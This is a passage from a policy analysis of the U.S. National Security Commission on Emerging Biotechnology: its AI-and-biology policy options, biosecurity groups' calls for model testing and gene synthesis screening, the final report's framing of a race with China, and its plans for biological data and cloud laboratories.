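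The commissioners argued that the potential for misuse makes it even more important for the United States and its allies to lead in developing both biotechnology and its guardrails. The argument is plausible for international norms, since countries with strong industries usually have more say over them. It is less convincing for accidents or lone attackers. Someone who downloads a dangerous American model gets the same help from it whether or not the United States is ahead.

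### Eleven options for AI and biology

On January 31, 2024, NSCEB staff published *Policy Options for AIxBio*, the fourth paper in their series. They described the options as ideas the commission was considering as it moved toward official recommendations. They expected design tools to have a "ChatGPT moment" soon, and wanted the United States to lead in building these tools and setting international norms for them.

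Seven of the eleven options would promote the technology:

- A central office would require agencies to collect and standardize biological data, and would encourage wider access to it while protecting privacy.
- The Department of Energy could dedicate a high-performance computing cluster to AI-enabled biology.
- The National Science Foundation could run a pilot program that gives researchers computing, models and data specific to biology.
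- Federal research agencies could establish a national network of cloud laboratories for outside researchers.
- An agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could form a consortium of government, industry and universities to share data and best practices.
- Congress could create a working group within a body such as the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
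- The Defense Department could set up a "sandbox", a partnership with industry to test near-term uses in national security.

Only two options would oversee AI models directly. In one, federal agencies would bring AI developers and scientific journals together to write guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models and on guardrails for models open to the public. In the other, Congress would authorize NIST, in consultation with the intelligence agencies, to set up an independent group to assess the biological risks of AI models. The group would adapt its assessments to the type of model and work quickly enough not to stifle innovation. As described, it could advise but not stop a release. The staff did not say whether developers would have to submit their models, or what would happen if the group found one dangerous.

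The last two options concerned future risk. The intelligence agencies could assess emerging threats and countermeasures every year, with help from universities and industry. Their report would be unclassified but might have a classified annex. The staff expected these assessments to justify changes in oversight. An executive-branch office could also compare American biotechnology with that of strategic adversaries. None of the eleven options concerned gene synthesis screening, although the commissioners had raised it only a month earlier.

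### Oversight and competitive advantage

The staff wanted the comparison with adversaries partly so that the government could "appropriately calibrate AIxBio oversight policies to prevent ceding any competitive advantage." They did not explain how the calibration would work. It might involve a case where officials learn that a new design tool could help an expert make a virus more transmissible, and consider requiring its American developer to restrict access.

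If a Chinese company has released an equally capable tool that anyone can download, the restriction would burden American researchers and do little to stop an attacker. In that case, the comparison is useful for safety as well as commerce. But if the Chinese company keeps its tool private, an American restriction would still keep the capability away from most attackers. The staff's principle would still count against the restriction, because American researchers would lose ground to their Chinese counterparts.

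Read literally, the word "any" in the staff's sentence rules out all oversight that would lose the country an advantage, however serious the danger. Most people would instead weigh lost competitiveness against the harm that a rule prevents. The staff may not have intended an absolute limit, but they proposed no exception for catastrophic risks.

### What the four organizations wanted first

Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) wrote *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* for the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological program (NTI|bio), and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University. The organizations praised the commission for including misuse among its pillars, and described at length what AI could do for diagnosis, vaccines and clinical trials.

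They asked the commission to give priority to two kinds of AI capability that pose pandemic risks. The first makes it faster or easier to bring back viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or exist only in laboratories and repositories. The second helps people create new or enhanced biological constructs that could start a pandemic. They argued that if the government concentrated on this narrow set, the vast majority of work on AI and biology could go ahead unobstructed.

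These definitions had no threshold, and even a good search engine makes some of this work easier. The current wording in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio*, a page on the center's work, is stricter, covering only models that would "greatly" or "substantially" help. The center has also broadened it to include outbreaks among animals and plants.

The organizations agreed that the government should know where the United States stands against its competitors, but wrote that oversight should not be "primarily calibrated" by that knowledge. They said its main aim should be to protect the public from the gravest risks, above all pandemics. The staff had not called competition the primary consideration, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But the organizations, unlike the staff, would start by deciding which dangers the public should not have to bear, and then leave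 industry as much room as possible.

The table compares the two positions.

| Subject | Commission staff, January 2024 | Four organizations, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological data | Collect, standardize and share it through a central office | Agree, with controlled access to data that raise pandemic risk |
| Computing | A dedicated cluster and a research pilot | Agree, if access depends on safety and security rules |
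| Cloud laboratories | A national network | Agree, with checks on samples, users and experiments |
| Consortium | Share data and best practices | Strongly agree, with priority for information on serious risks |
| International work | A group within a body such as the Five Eyes | Cooperate more widely, and seek common norms and requirements |
| Defense sandbox | Test near-term uses | Agree |
| Risk-assessment group | Independent, flexible and fast | Strongly agree, but define its duties first and test the riskiest tools more rigorously |
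| Publication | Guidance for developers and journals | Agree, but review risky work before it starts |
| Intelligence assessments | Every year | Agree, alongside measures that reduce risk |
| Competitive analysis | Use it to calibrate oversight | Use it as one input |
| Testing before deployment | No requirement | Mandatory for models with significant potential for misuse |
| Gene synthesis screening | No option in this paper | Mandatory for all sellers, and buyers must use sellers that screen |
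| Access to design tools | Guidance on publication and guardrails | Consider limits for the most dangerous tools |

### Testing models before release

The organizations' most demanding request was mandatory evaluations. Developers of models with significant potential for misuse would have to test them before deployment, including by red teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous abilities. A federal agency would audit the models and report to Congress on the further powers it needed. Developers could respond to a dangerous result by removing hazardous training data, trying to make the model unlearn it, or keeping dangerous information from the public.

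This would fill the gap in the staff's plan for a risk-assessment group. The organizations pointed out that it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to audit a model or to act if it found one dangerous. Without that authority, even an excellent assessment might have no effect.

The proposal's weakness is that somebody must test many models to find the few that pose a pandemic risk. The organizations wanted to reduce this burden by using quick assessments for most tools and rigorous ones for a small subset, but they left the new group to decide which models to cover. Large AI companies can probably afford the tests, but design tools often come from academic groups with less money. Many of these groups publish their model weights, the files that let anyone run a model. The organizations acknowledged that scientists value this openness and asked funders and developers to reconsider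 it only for tools that could increase high-consequence risks.

The organizations were more critical of the staff's plan for publication standards. They agreed that guidance would help, but warned that relying heavily on it would fail because publication comes at the end of a project, after collaborators have already shared the dangerous information with each other, often without security protocols. Journals do not want to make these decisions and have frequently asked the government to make them earlier. The organizations therefore wanted federal review before anyone funds or begins risky work. This is among their best arguments because it is based on years of experience with research on dangerous pathogens and does not depend on a forecast about AI.

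### Orders, laboratories and data

The organizations also wanted controls at the point where a digital design becomes physical. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had required synthesis screening for federally funded life-science research, which left out buyers without federal money. The organizations asked for a law requiring all sellers to screen every customer and order, and all buyers to use only sellers that did so. Buyers without federal money are still not covered. The Congressional Research Service reports that the White House's screening policy of November 5, 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers. Earlier in 2026, researchers and companies had asked Congress in an open letter to make screening mandatory.

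The staff had listed a "safe and secure laboratory venue" among the benefits of cloud laboratories. The organizations also saw new security problems, since these laboratories reduce the skill an experiment requires. Customers ship in biological samples whose contents the laboratory has few ways to verify, and companies were already developing AI assistants that would let users program the equipment in plain language. The organizations wanted operators to verify samples, check customers' identities, and log users and experiments. In their detailed comments they wanted these rules in place before the government built a national network, but in their summary they also accepted introducing them at the same time.

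The later laboratory trial with novices makes this request look more important, because a cloud laboratory could do some of the hands-on work that most participants failed at.

The request about hazardous data was equally sensible. The organizations imagined an automated laboratory that runs thousands of experiments and records how changes to a virus affect its transmission or its ability to evade immunity. They acknowledged that no laboratory could yet do this, but wanted access to such data controlled before one could. A year later, the National Academies named missing data as one reason that design tools could not reliably make a pathogen more dangerous, so anyone who generated the data would remove one of the obstacles.

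The staff saw the shortage mainly as an obstacle to progress. In June 2024, two months after the joint response, they published NSCEB's *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data and Standardization* (2024), which describes biological data as a strategic asset and its scarcity as a bottleneck. It does not discuss data that might be too dangerous to share. Most biological data carry no such risk, so an exception for the hazardous part would have changed their plan little.

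### A commissioner's testimony

One commissioner, Alexander Titus, had already explained why he wanted the government to gather more evidence before it regulated, in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (2023). He addressed the Senate's AI Insight Forum on December 6, 2023, at a session about "doomsday scenarios", and gave his personal views as a researcher at the University of Southern California. The other speakers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer.

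Titus warned that officials may delay medicines and food production if they overestimate the risk, and that the technology may advance without any effective way to measure the danger if they underestimate it. He said every red team he had spoken to found that LLMs could assemble information useful for an attack. He had asked how much of that information was already on the internet, but to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison. He therefore asked for baselines, including measurements of how well AI systems can generate completely new sequences and whether those sequences get past screening more easily than an expert's.

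He also proposed "violet teaming", which would add economists, ethicists, health care providers and others to the usual red teams, so that policymakers hear about the drawbacks of restriction as well as its benefits. He described a doomsday scenario that he thought people rarely discuss, in which fear leads to unnecessary limits on AI and patients die for lack of drugs it could have helped develop. But he saw good reason to improve screening at DNA synthesis companies, a change the four organizations would also request.

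In the trials with novices, researchers have since made some of the comparisons Titus wanted. Some of his other tests are harder to carry out safely. He suggested that a model would be shown to be dangerous if it generated a pathogen with a new adaptive trait and experiments confirmed the result, but somebody would have to make the pathogen to run those experiments. The organizations wanted strong governance in place before anyone ran experiments to validate models that predict such traits.

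Titus later came closer to the biosecurity organizations' approach. *AI & Bio*, from his newsletter The Connected Ideas Project, supports deciding in advance what evidence should trigger what action, which would address a weakness of asking for baselines alone. In *AI × Bio and the Vanishing Middle*, a piece from the same newsletter on the debate in 2026, he argues that oversight should depend on how severe a possible harm is and whether anyone could reverse it. A pandemic would be severe and hard to reverse, so this reasoning leads to something like the organizations' tiers.

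Senator Todd Young, another commissioner, had helped organize the forum. He told reporters that he wanted "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels", according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. The staff's proposed risk-assessment group could have supplied one.

### The case for each approach

The best case for the staff's approach is that little was known in January 2024. Researchers had few baselines, the government had few people trained in both AI and biology, and a law could have locked in the wrong tests, imposing costs for years while finding little danger. A flexible group could learn as it worked. American rules would also not bind foreign developers, and a country that slowed its own industry might lose influence over international norms. These are good reasons to begin with research and advice, but they do not justify refusing to give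 up any competitive advantage.

The organizations argue that a pandemic is irreversible and that a government needs legal authority before it finds a dangerous model. Congress may take years to grant that authority, and a developer can release a model in a day. Their focus on two classes of risk also limits what the country would lose by acting early, if regulators can identify the relevant models at little expense.

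The organizations' request for testing no longer looks premature, because the largest developers now test their models for biological risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has passed no law establishing broad federal authority over AI, so testing is still not a general legal duty. The organizations were also right about competition. Considering it can help officials predict whether a rule will work, but a pandemic would be just as deadly for Americans if their country led the world in biotechnology.

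The commission kept collecting responses to the staff's options that spring. In a May 2024 statement welcoming a Senate roadmap on AI, it announced that its legislative proposals would cover data for training AI models, communication between government and industry, and continuing risk assessments. The statement did not mention mandatory evaluations or gene synthesis screening.

After the final report appeared, NTI (2025), one of the four organizations, also asked Congress to reserve at least 1 to 2 percent of federal biotechnology investment for innovation in biosafety and biosecurity. That share of the commission's proposed $15 billion would be $150 million to $300 million.

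## Why the final report treats AI-enabled biology as a race with China

In January 2024 the commission's staff listed slow adoption of AI as one risk among three. By April 2025 the commissioners had made falling behind the central danger. In NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), which they endorsed unanimously, they describe AI-enabled biology as a race that the United States must win. Their argument has five steps:

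1. AI is turning biology from a science of discovery into a field of design.
2. A breakthrough comparable to the release of ChatGPT is coming.
3. The country that gets there first will keep its lead.
4. China is catching up with the United States and is ahead in some areas.
5. The United States therefore has about three years to speed up its own biotechnology and slow China's.

There is good evidence of what AI can do for biology and of China's progress, but only weak evidence that the winner would keep its lead, and the report's conclusion depends heavily on that claim. If a country that falls behind can catch up, losing the race would still be harmful, but the three-year deadline would matter much less.

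### The futures the commissioners feared

The executive summary opens with a story in which researchers in Shanghai develop a drug that effectively ends cancer, and Americans come to rely on it. During a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing cuts off the supply, and Americans demand that their government abandon the island. The commissioners call this fiction but warn that something like it could soon happen.

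Later in the summary they describe four more catastrophes that could follow if the United States fails to act:

- Enemy soldiers with edited genes and brain implants overwhelm American forces.
- Engineered microbes silently weaken roads, buildings and bridges by degrading wood and concrete.
- A modified plant disease attacks American crops, and families go hungry.
- An adversary withholds basic medicines and chemotherapy during a war.

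This list does not include a pandemic. Elsewhere, the commissioners ask what it would mean for global security if an adversary used engineered pathogens against the United States, and they imagine lethal ones that nobody could trace.

The stories about the cancer drug and the withheld medicines concern trade, and making more drugs at home would reduce that threat. Leading the world in biotechnology would do less to counter the microbes or the crop disease, because a country can release a harmful organism without leading the industry. The commissioners reply that mastering biotechnology is the best way to prevent, detect and respond to an attack. This is partly right, but a government can pay for detection and vaccines whether or not its companies dominate the market.

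### From discovery to design

The commissioners compare biology today with chemistry in the 1880s, when chemical engineering led to plastics and synthetic fibers, and with physics in the 1940s, which led to the atomic bomb and the computer. Their main evidence is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists have used such tools to predict hundreds of millions of structures, and work that once took months or years can now take a weekend.

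AlphaFold is an example of prediction. A better example of design is David Baker's use of computers to create new proteins, for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. The commissioners also cite a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine generated with AI. They acknowledge that biology cannot yet be fully engineered, because most proteins do several jobs and the same DNA works differently in different cells.

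The commissioners expect engineering biology to become as easy as using a computer. The AI-generated bacteriophages and GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks have since strengthened this part of their argument.

### Tracing the figures on China

In 2010 American researchers published 45 percent of the world's most highly cited papers in synthetic biology, and Chinese researchers published 13 percent. By 2023 the American share had fallen to 7 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 percent. The report's endnote cites the Critical Technology Tracker, a database run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. ASPI ranks countries by their share of highly cited publications and by H-index, which combines the number of papers with how often they are cited.

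These figures measure influence among researchers. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), published on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist, specifies that the tracker covers research performance, not a country's overall strength in a technology. The commissioners headed their chart with a claim about "biotechnology" research, but the data cover only synthetic biology. CNAS (2025) puts China's high-impact research in the field at more than triple that of the United States, while the commission's figures put it at more than eight times. The difference may come from the years chosen, because ASPI's main ranking pools five years and the commissioners quoted single years.

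Citations are also a biased measure, because researchers tend to cite their compatriots. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, studied citations to articles in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021. They calculated each country's home bias by taking the share of its citations that came from its own researchers and subtracting its share of the world's publications. Chinese researchers supplied 57.2 percent of China's citations but only about 15 percent of the world's publications, a home bias of 42.3 points, compared with 15.9 points for the United States. After the correction for home bias, China fell from second place to fourth, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

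Removing the same excess from the commission's figures would change 60 and 7 to roughly 35 and 6. This adjustment is crude, because the study covers 20 broad fields and a share of top papers differs from a count of citations. It suggests that home bias exaggerates China's lead in synthetic biology but probably does not create it. Marina Zhang (2023), in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality*, objects instead that ASPI gives too little weight to the influence of journals and authors. She writes that the United States is well ahead in many fields when they are assessed by methods that map links between papers.

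The commissioners offer less evidence about AI itself. Their main example is BioMap, a company founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology firm Baidu. BioMap announced a life-science model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, and called it the largest of its kind. The endnote for this claim cites BioMap's own home page. A model's parameter count measures its size and does not show that it designs better proteins than a smaller American model, so the example is weak support for the claim that China has become a powerhouse in AI-enabled biotechnology.

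Some other figures are also less clear than they look. The commissioners report that China filed 22 percent of international patent applications in 2019, overtaking the United States, but that figure covers every technology. They write elsewhere that the United States has more biotechnology patents than any other country. Their figures on clinical trials are more relevant. Chinese companies launched 3 percent of trials in 2013 and 28 percent in 2023. The chart's heading calls this a 25 percent increase, but the share rose by 25 percentage points, to about nine times its 2013 level.

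### How much American companies depend on China

The commissioners report that 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies in a 2024 survey depended on WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contractor, and other China-based firms for at least part of their manufacturing. They later describe the whole American industry as "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec.

The survey supports only the weaker claim. Fierce Pharma reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, surveyed 134 people at 124 companies, most of them at firms with fewer than 250 employees. The 79 percent had at least one contract or product with a Chinese contractor of any kind, and about 9 percent had more than 25. The services included toxicology tests as well as manufacturing. BIO has about 1,200 members, so the survey covered a small part of the industry.

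The answers about switching manufacturers are better evidence of dependence. For approved medicines, 52 percent of respondents said a switch could take two to eight years. About 18 percent thought a disruption could affect more than half a million patients.

Dependence on Chinese medicines is harder to establish. The commissioners write that the United States imports "up to 90%" of its most commonly used medicine from China, naming ibuprofen and two other drugs. *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit*, a detailed response to the commission from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives much lower figures for the whole market. In 2024, China supplied less than 6 percent of American imports of finished pharmaceuticals and 8 percent of the active ingredients in prescription medicines. Both accounts could be accurate, because dependence may be extreme for a few drugs but modest overall, and Chinese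 chemicals often reach Americans through factories in other countries. But companies make most of these cheap generics by ordinary chemistry, so a shortage, though a serious problem, would be little evidence of who leads in AI-enabled biology.

### China's position in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence confirms that China is a strong competitor but does not show that it leads everywhere. In ASPI's December 2025 update, China led research in 66 of 74 technologies. *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* (You, 2025) lists synthetic biology among them. According to the same ASPI update, the United States still employs the largest share of the world's most-cited researchers across the technologies covered.

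In June 2025, a broader index from Harvard's Belfer Center ranked the United States first in biotechnology. NBC DFW reported that the index described the gap as narrow and that, of five critical technologies, it identified biotechnology as China's most immediate opportunity to overtake the United States.

Commercial evidence increasingly favors China. Lee's *The next tech war?* reports that Chinese companies' cross-border licensing deals were worth a record $60 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These deals are better evidence of capability than citations because foreign companies are committing money to Chinese drugs. However, the announced values usually include payments that depend on later success. Pharma Manufacturing's *US biotech leadership at risk as China dominates manufacturing* (2026) reports a survey of 117 American industry and academic leaders, in which respondents put China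 ahead in manufacturing scale, contract capacity and raw materials.

Some experts outside the commission share its alarm. Huang's *A Biopharmaceutical Superpower* quotes Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, as saying in March 2026 that China was challenging American dominance in biotechnology for the first time in recent decades. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that the United States risks "biotechnological surprise" without swift action.

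The United States has also weakened its own position. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commission did its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding and pushed a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff out of government. In June 2026, the commission noted that none of three announced American facilities for scaling up industrial biotechnology was operating, according to IANS (2026). In 2025, China announced partnerships with 43 companies to build pilot plants.

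### Whether an early lead lasts

The commissioners write that if China reaches biotechnology's ChatGPT moment first, "no matter how fast we run, we will never catch up." They do not say what would count as such a moment. Elsewhere they are less certain and write that the United States may never recover.

The final report's own examples mostly suggest that countries can catch up. Americans were the first to fly but fell behind in military aviation before the First World War, then dominated it in the Second. Americans also invented computer chips, nearly lost the ability to make the most advanced ones, and became a global hub for them again after Congress passed subsidies in 2022. In biotechnology, the United States has led since the 1970s, but China has come close to catching up.

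ChatGPT is not a clear example of a permanent lead either. OpenAI released it in 2022, and by the summer of 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had comparable models. All three companies are American-owned, so a defender of the commission could fairly reply that the country kept its lead even though OpenAI did not. But three years is a short time in which to test a claim about what will "never" happen.

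Manufacturing offers a better argument for lasting advantage. China has more than 100 biotechnology research parks, and the commissioners expect these to train more students, who would help the industry grow faster. Contractors also learn from every order. Since a drug company may need years to replace its manufacturer, it could remain dependent on an early leader for a long time. Data might provide another advantage, because a government can restrict access to it. Scott Moore and Abigail Coplin's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (ChinaFile, 2022) describes a national gene bank in China with more than 27 million biological samples.

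The commissioners write that much of biotechnology's value lies in people, data, intellectual property and industrial processes, which export controls do not easily contain. This undermines their claim that defeat would be permanent, because if American know-how leaks to China, Chinese know-how should also leak to the United States.

### What critics of the race answer

ChinaTalk objects that "biotechnology" is too broad a term for one race. Medicine, agriculture, industrial products and defense have different investors, regulators and timelines, so a country could lead in cancer drugs and lag in bioplastics. ChinaTalk also finds that China's system is less coordinated than the commissioners suggest. Ministries and provinces fund overlapping projects, short grants discourage risky research, and many companies have cut research since the pandemic.

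The two accounts also give different figures on talent. The commissioners report that more than 80 percent of Chinese PhDs who study abroad return home. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 2019, more than 90 percent of Chinese AI specialists educated in the United States had stayed in the country. The figures cover different groups, so they do not contradict each other, but ChinaTalk's is more relevant to AI. ChinaTalk still takes the competition seriously and calls the commission's proposed $15 billion a necessary first step.

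Moore and Coplin argue for cooperation on the grounds that progress in biotechnology depends more on collaboration across borders, especially between the United States and China, than progress in other high-tech industries does. The final report contains some support for this. American and French scientists worked together on the CRISPR gene-editing tool, and BioMap has an office in California.

The commissioners argue that China has used this openness to acquire American technology. In 2012, for example, the Chinese genomics company BGI bought Complete Genomics, an American sequencing firm. They also write that WuXi AppTec transferred American intellectual property to the Chinese government. They present this serious allegation as an established fact, but their source is a Reuters article about what US intelligence officials told senators.

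The commentator Richard Hanania objects to treating China's gains as American losses. He attributes China's rise partly to a 2018 reform that lets clinical trials begin unless the regulator objects within a set time. He also concedes that fear of losing may encourage useful American reforms. His objection is the most direct challenge to the race framing, because a cancer drug from Shanghai would save American lives as long as Americans could buy it. The commissioners open with a story about the possibility of losing that access. More suppliers and larger stockpiles would reduce that danger without the United States having to lead the whole field.

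### The three-year deadline

The commissioners present the three-year window as a conclusion from two years of research, but the executive summary includes no calculation to support it. The report is also inconsistent about where the United States stands now. The chair and vice chair write in their opening letter that the country is falling behind in key areas, while the first chapter says that it still "enjoys the global lead".

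The commission has since repeated the deadline without changing it. In December, NSCEB (2025) wrote that policymakers had three years to retain leadership "or in some cases regain" it, which implies that a country can recover a lost lead. NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026) warned in February that the United States was losing and that China was moving faster than expected. By June, NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026) was claiming that China was "actively running the NSCEB's playbook". If China is moving faster than expected, the three-year window should have shortened. The deadline is probably best understood as a judgment of urgency, useful for persuading Congress to act.

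### Slowing China down

The commissioners want a two-track strategy to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." The table lists the main measures for slowing China down.

| Measure | What the commissioners proposed | Limits they set |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier ban | Companies that work with national security agencies or the health department could not use Chinese biotechnology suppliers that the government considers a threat | Time to wind down long contracts |
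| Supplier disclosure | Companies would report when they rely on a single supplier in a country of concern | Only public companies in critical technologies |
| Outbound investment | Investors would notify the government when they put money into sensitive Chinese biotechnology | A Treasury report after one year would inform any ban |
| Inbound investment | The committee that reviews foreign investment would cover more joint ventures and newly built facilities | Faster review for some allied countries |
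| Export controls | The Commerce Department would consider blocking sales of certain advanced equipment to all of China | Narrow controls, removed when they stop helping |
| Data transfers | Congress would check that existing rules keep bulk and sensitive biological data from China | New powers only where warranted |
| Trade | The International Trade Commission would investigate whether China sells biotechnology products below cost | Duties only if it finds harm |

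The commissioners budgeted $85 million of their $15.1 billion total for these measures, all of it for reviewing foreign investment and investigating trade. Companies and patients would bear most of the cost. BioCentury's *Anti-China bills portend massive blow to biotech* (2024) surveyed the industry about earlier bills against Chinese suppliers and found deep concern about replacing lost manufacturing capacity. BIO's chief executive nevertheless supported a gradual separation for national security reasons.

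The supplier ban follows most directly from the evidence, because it addresses a dependence that companies have confirmed. It would cover firms on existing government lists, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and any others the President designates. The investment proposal is weaker than its title suggests. It would only require investors to report what they do, although the commissioners write that it would ensure American money does not support dangerous Chinese biotechnology. The information would still be useful, since about a fifth of transactions involving American investment in China have no reported value.

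Export controls fit the race argument least well. The commissioners explain that controls worked against China's chip industry because only a few allied countries make the necessary equipment. Biotechnology has few such chokepoints, so controls would delay China less. They could also hurt small American companies, some of which must do business with China or close. The commissioners therefore want officials to drop controls that set back American leadership.

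Others want a harder line. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, complained in testimony to the International Trade Commission in May 2026 that the government had not made full use of procurement bans, investment reviews and export controls.

### Working with China "where prudent"

The commissioners set out four principles. The United States should promote innovation in biotechnology, be the partner of choice for other countries, and use national security tools to protect its industry. It should also work with the international community, "including China where prudent", on best practices and standards for biosafety and biosecurity. They say better standards could prevent or reduce biological threats "regardless of their origin".

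This last principle covers laboratory accidents, which winning the race would not prevent. The commissioners also give reasons to distrust China. They write that it withheld critical information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and they cite a State Department assessment that some Chinese research may violate the treaty banning biological weapons.

None of the 49 recommendations, as listed, proposes a way to work with China. The closest is a $50 million plan for the State Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support international norms, and its summary does not mention China. Officials would have to decide for themselves when cooperation is prudent.

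## The plan for biological data, automated laboratories and research

In its final report, NSCEB devotes about $8.7 billion of its $15.1 billion to speeding up American science, through seven recommendations that would help scientists train AI models on biology and test what the models design. The commissioners explain in detail how the government could make biological data more useful, but they do not consider that some of the data could help a model design a dangerous virus.

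| Recommendation | Who would run it | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1a: Web of Biological Data | Department of Energy | $700 million |
| 4.1b: Standards for AI-ready data | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | $890 million |
| 4.1c: Sequencing of public lands | Department of the Interior | $355 million |
| 4.1d: Network of cloud laboratories | National Science Foundation | $80 million |
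| 4.3a: Six Centers for Biotechnology | Department of Energy | $1.2 billion |
| 4.3b: Grand challenge to make biology predictably engineerable | A lead agency, not yet chosen | At least $5 billion |
| 4.3c: Grand challenge on manufacturing at scale | Several agencies | $490 million |

The commissioners count the Web and the Centers among their top priorities. The figure for standards is uncertain because a more detailed budget elsewhere in the final report adds up to only $640 million.

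### Why models need good data

The commissioners use AlphaFold to explain why data matter. For decades, scientists worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly one at a time, and deposited them in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. Each submission must meet quality requirements and include detailed metadata describing the data and how scientists obtained them. Google DeepMind could therefore train AlphaFold on a large collection of consistently recorded structures. The commissioners conclude that the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry would have been impossible without such datasets.

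Most biological data are in worse condition. Laboratories organize their records for their own purposes, and even two in the same institution may do it differently. A researcher combining their results might spend months answering a single question. The National Center for Biotechnology Information has one of the world's most comprehensive collections of genomic data, but keeps it in separate databases that were not designed to be used together. Some data do not exist yet. American natural history collections hold an estimated 800 million to 1 billion specimens, and researchers have not used most of them.

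AlphaFold is also an unusually favorable example. Data on the positions of a protein's atoms are largely comparable across laboratories, whereas a microbe's measured growth rate depends on its food, the temperature and the instrument. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' 2025 report, notes that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. The commissioners are right to ask for better data as well as more of it, but the success of the Protein Data Bank may be hard to repeat for whole cells.

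### One entry point and one standard

The Web of Biological Data would give researchers a single place to find and use data from many sources. A Department of Energy national laboratory would manage it. For the first two years, the laboratory would work with existing datasets, and NIST would help it test the system and make different formats compatible. The laboratory would then start connecting the Web to all existing biological data from federally funded sources, and eventually to as many other sources as possible. The Web would also host new data and offer software for analyzing them.

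A shared entry point is of little use if the datasets behind it do not fit together. The commissioners therefore want NIST to define "AI-ready" biological data, which would have to meet at least six criteria:

- The data work with the Web.
- They come with metadata that a computer can read, so that other people can reuse them.
- Researchers can convert them to a common scale and combine them with other datasets.
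- They include all controls (the comparison measurements) and all outputs.
- Software can retrieve them automatically within one year of collection.
- They are available in raw, unprocessed form.

NIST would spend two years writing the definition and checking that it does not overburden researchers. Over the next three years it would apply the requirement to large datasets, with case-by-case exemptions. The commissioners want agencies to do this partly by amending the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for contracts. Universities receive most of their federal research money as grants, which that rulebook does not cover, so agencies would also have to change their grant conditions. *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025) describes how Congress has since taken up a similar idea for data the Defense Department funds.

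### New data from parks and robots

Two recommendations would produce data that nobody has collected. Under the Sequencing Public Lands Initiative, scientists would sequence the genomes of animals, plants, fungi and bacteria on federal land. The Department of the Interior would choose five national parks by competition for the first two years, judging each on its inventory of species, research questions, education plans and arrangements for collecting samples. Twenty more parks would follow, and then forests, wildlife refuges and other public land. The commissioners hope that organisms from extreme places, such as Yellowstone's hot springs, will reveal useful adaptations. But genomes show only what an organism is made of, and designing useful proteins with a model also requires measurements of what proteins do.

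Cloud laboratories could supply those measurements. Scientists write instructions remotely, and automated equipment carries them out, usually for a fee. The commissioners distinguish these from autonomous laboratories, where AI software also plans the experiments and learns from the results. Several companies already run cloud laboratories, but building or using one is expensive. The National Science Foundation would first assess what exists and write a plan. It would then award grants for at least two new laboratories, followed by at least three more, and coordinate them with existing ones.

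The $80 million budget looks small. If all of it went to five new laboratories, each would get $16 million, and the Foundation must also maintain the wider network. The Commission calls the costs of building and staffing such a laboratory significant.

### Centers and grand challenges

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories would compete to host the six Centers for Biotechnology. Each center would have its own specialty. The centers would give researchers from universities, companies and government access to supercomputers and advanced measuring instruments, and would take on large projects with some risk of failure. The commissioners complain that most federal money for biotechnology goes to incremental work.

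Most of the new research money would go to one goal, making biology "predictably engineerable". An electrical engineer can design a circuit and expect it to work, but a biologist who rewrites a cell's DNA often has to try many versions. The commissioners divide the goal into four problems:

- Work out how an organism's genes determine its physical traits.
- Develop more precise tools for editing organisms, without unintended effects.
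- Build a "digital twin" of a cell, a computer model that predicts how the real one will behave.
- Find early signs that a process will still work in a factory.

Agencies would give every selected team basic funding, with more for teams that reached milestones and a large award for a team that solved a major problem. Paying for results should work well for goals that officials can test. It is harder to tell when biology as a whole has become predictable, so program managers would have to write the tests themselves. The separate $490 million challenge would fund research on raw materials, equipment and production organisms to make products that work in the laboratory cheaper to manufacture.

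### From a soil bacterium to a trained model

Suppose that a university laboratory with a federal grant studies an enzyme that a soil bacterium uses to break down plant fiber. The team makes 5,000 variants of the enzyme and measures how well each works at three temperatures. Today the results might end up in spreadsheets that only the team understands. Under the commission's plan, they would take a different route:

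1. The team saves the raw instrument readings, including those from control samples with no enzyme. It records the bacterial strain, temperatures, units and methods in a format that a computer can read.
2. Within a year of collection, the team makes the data available for software to retrieve and connects them to the Web.
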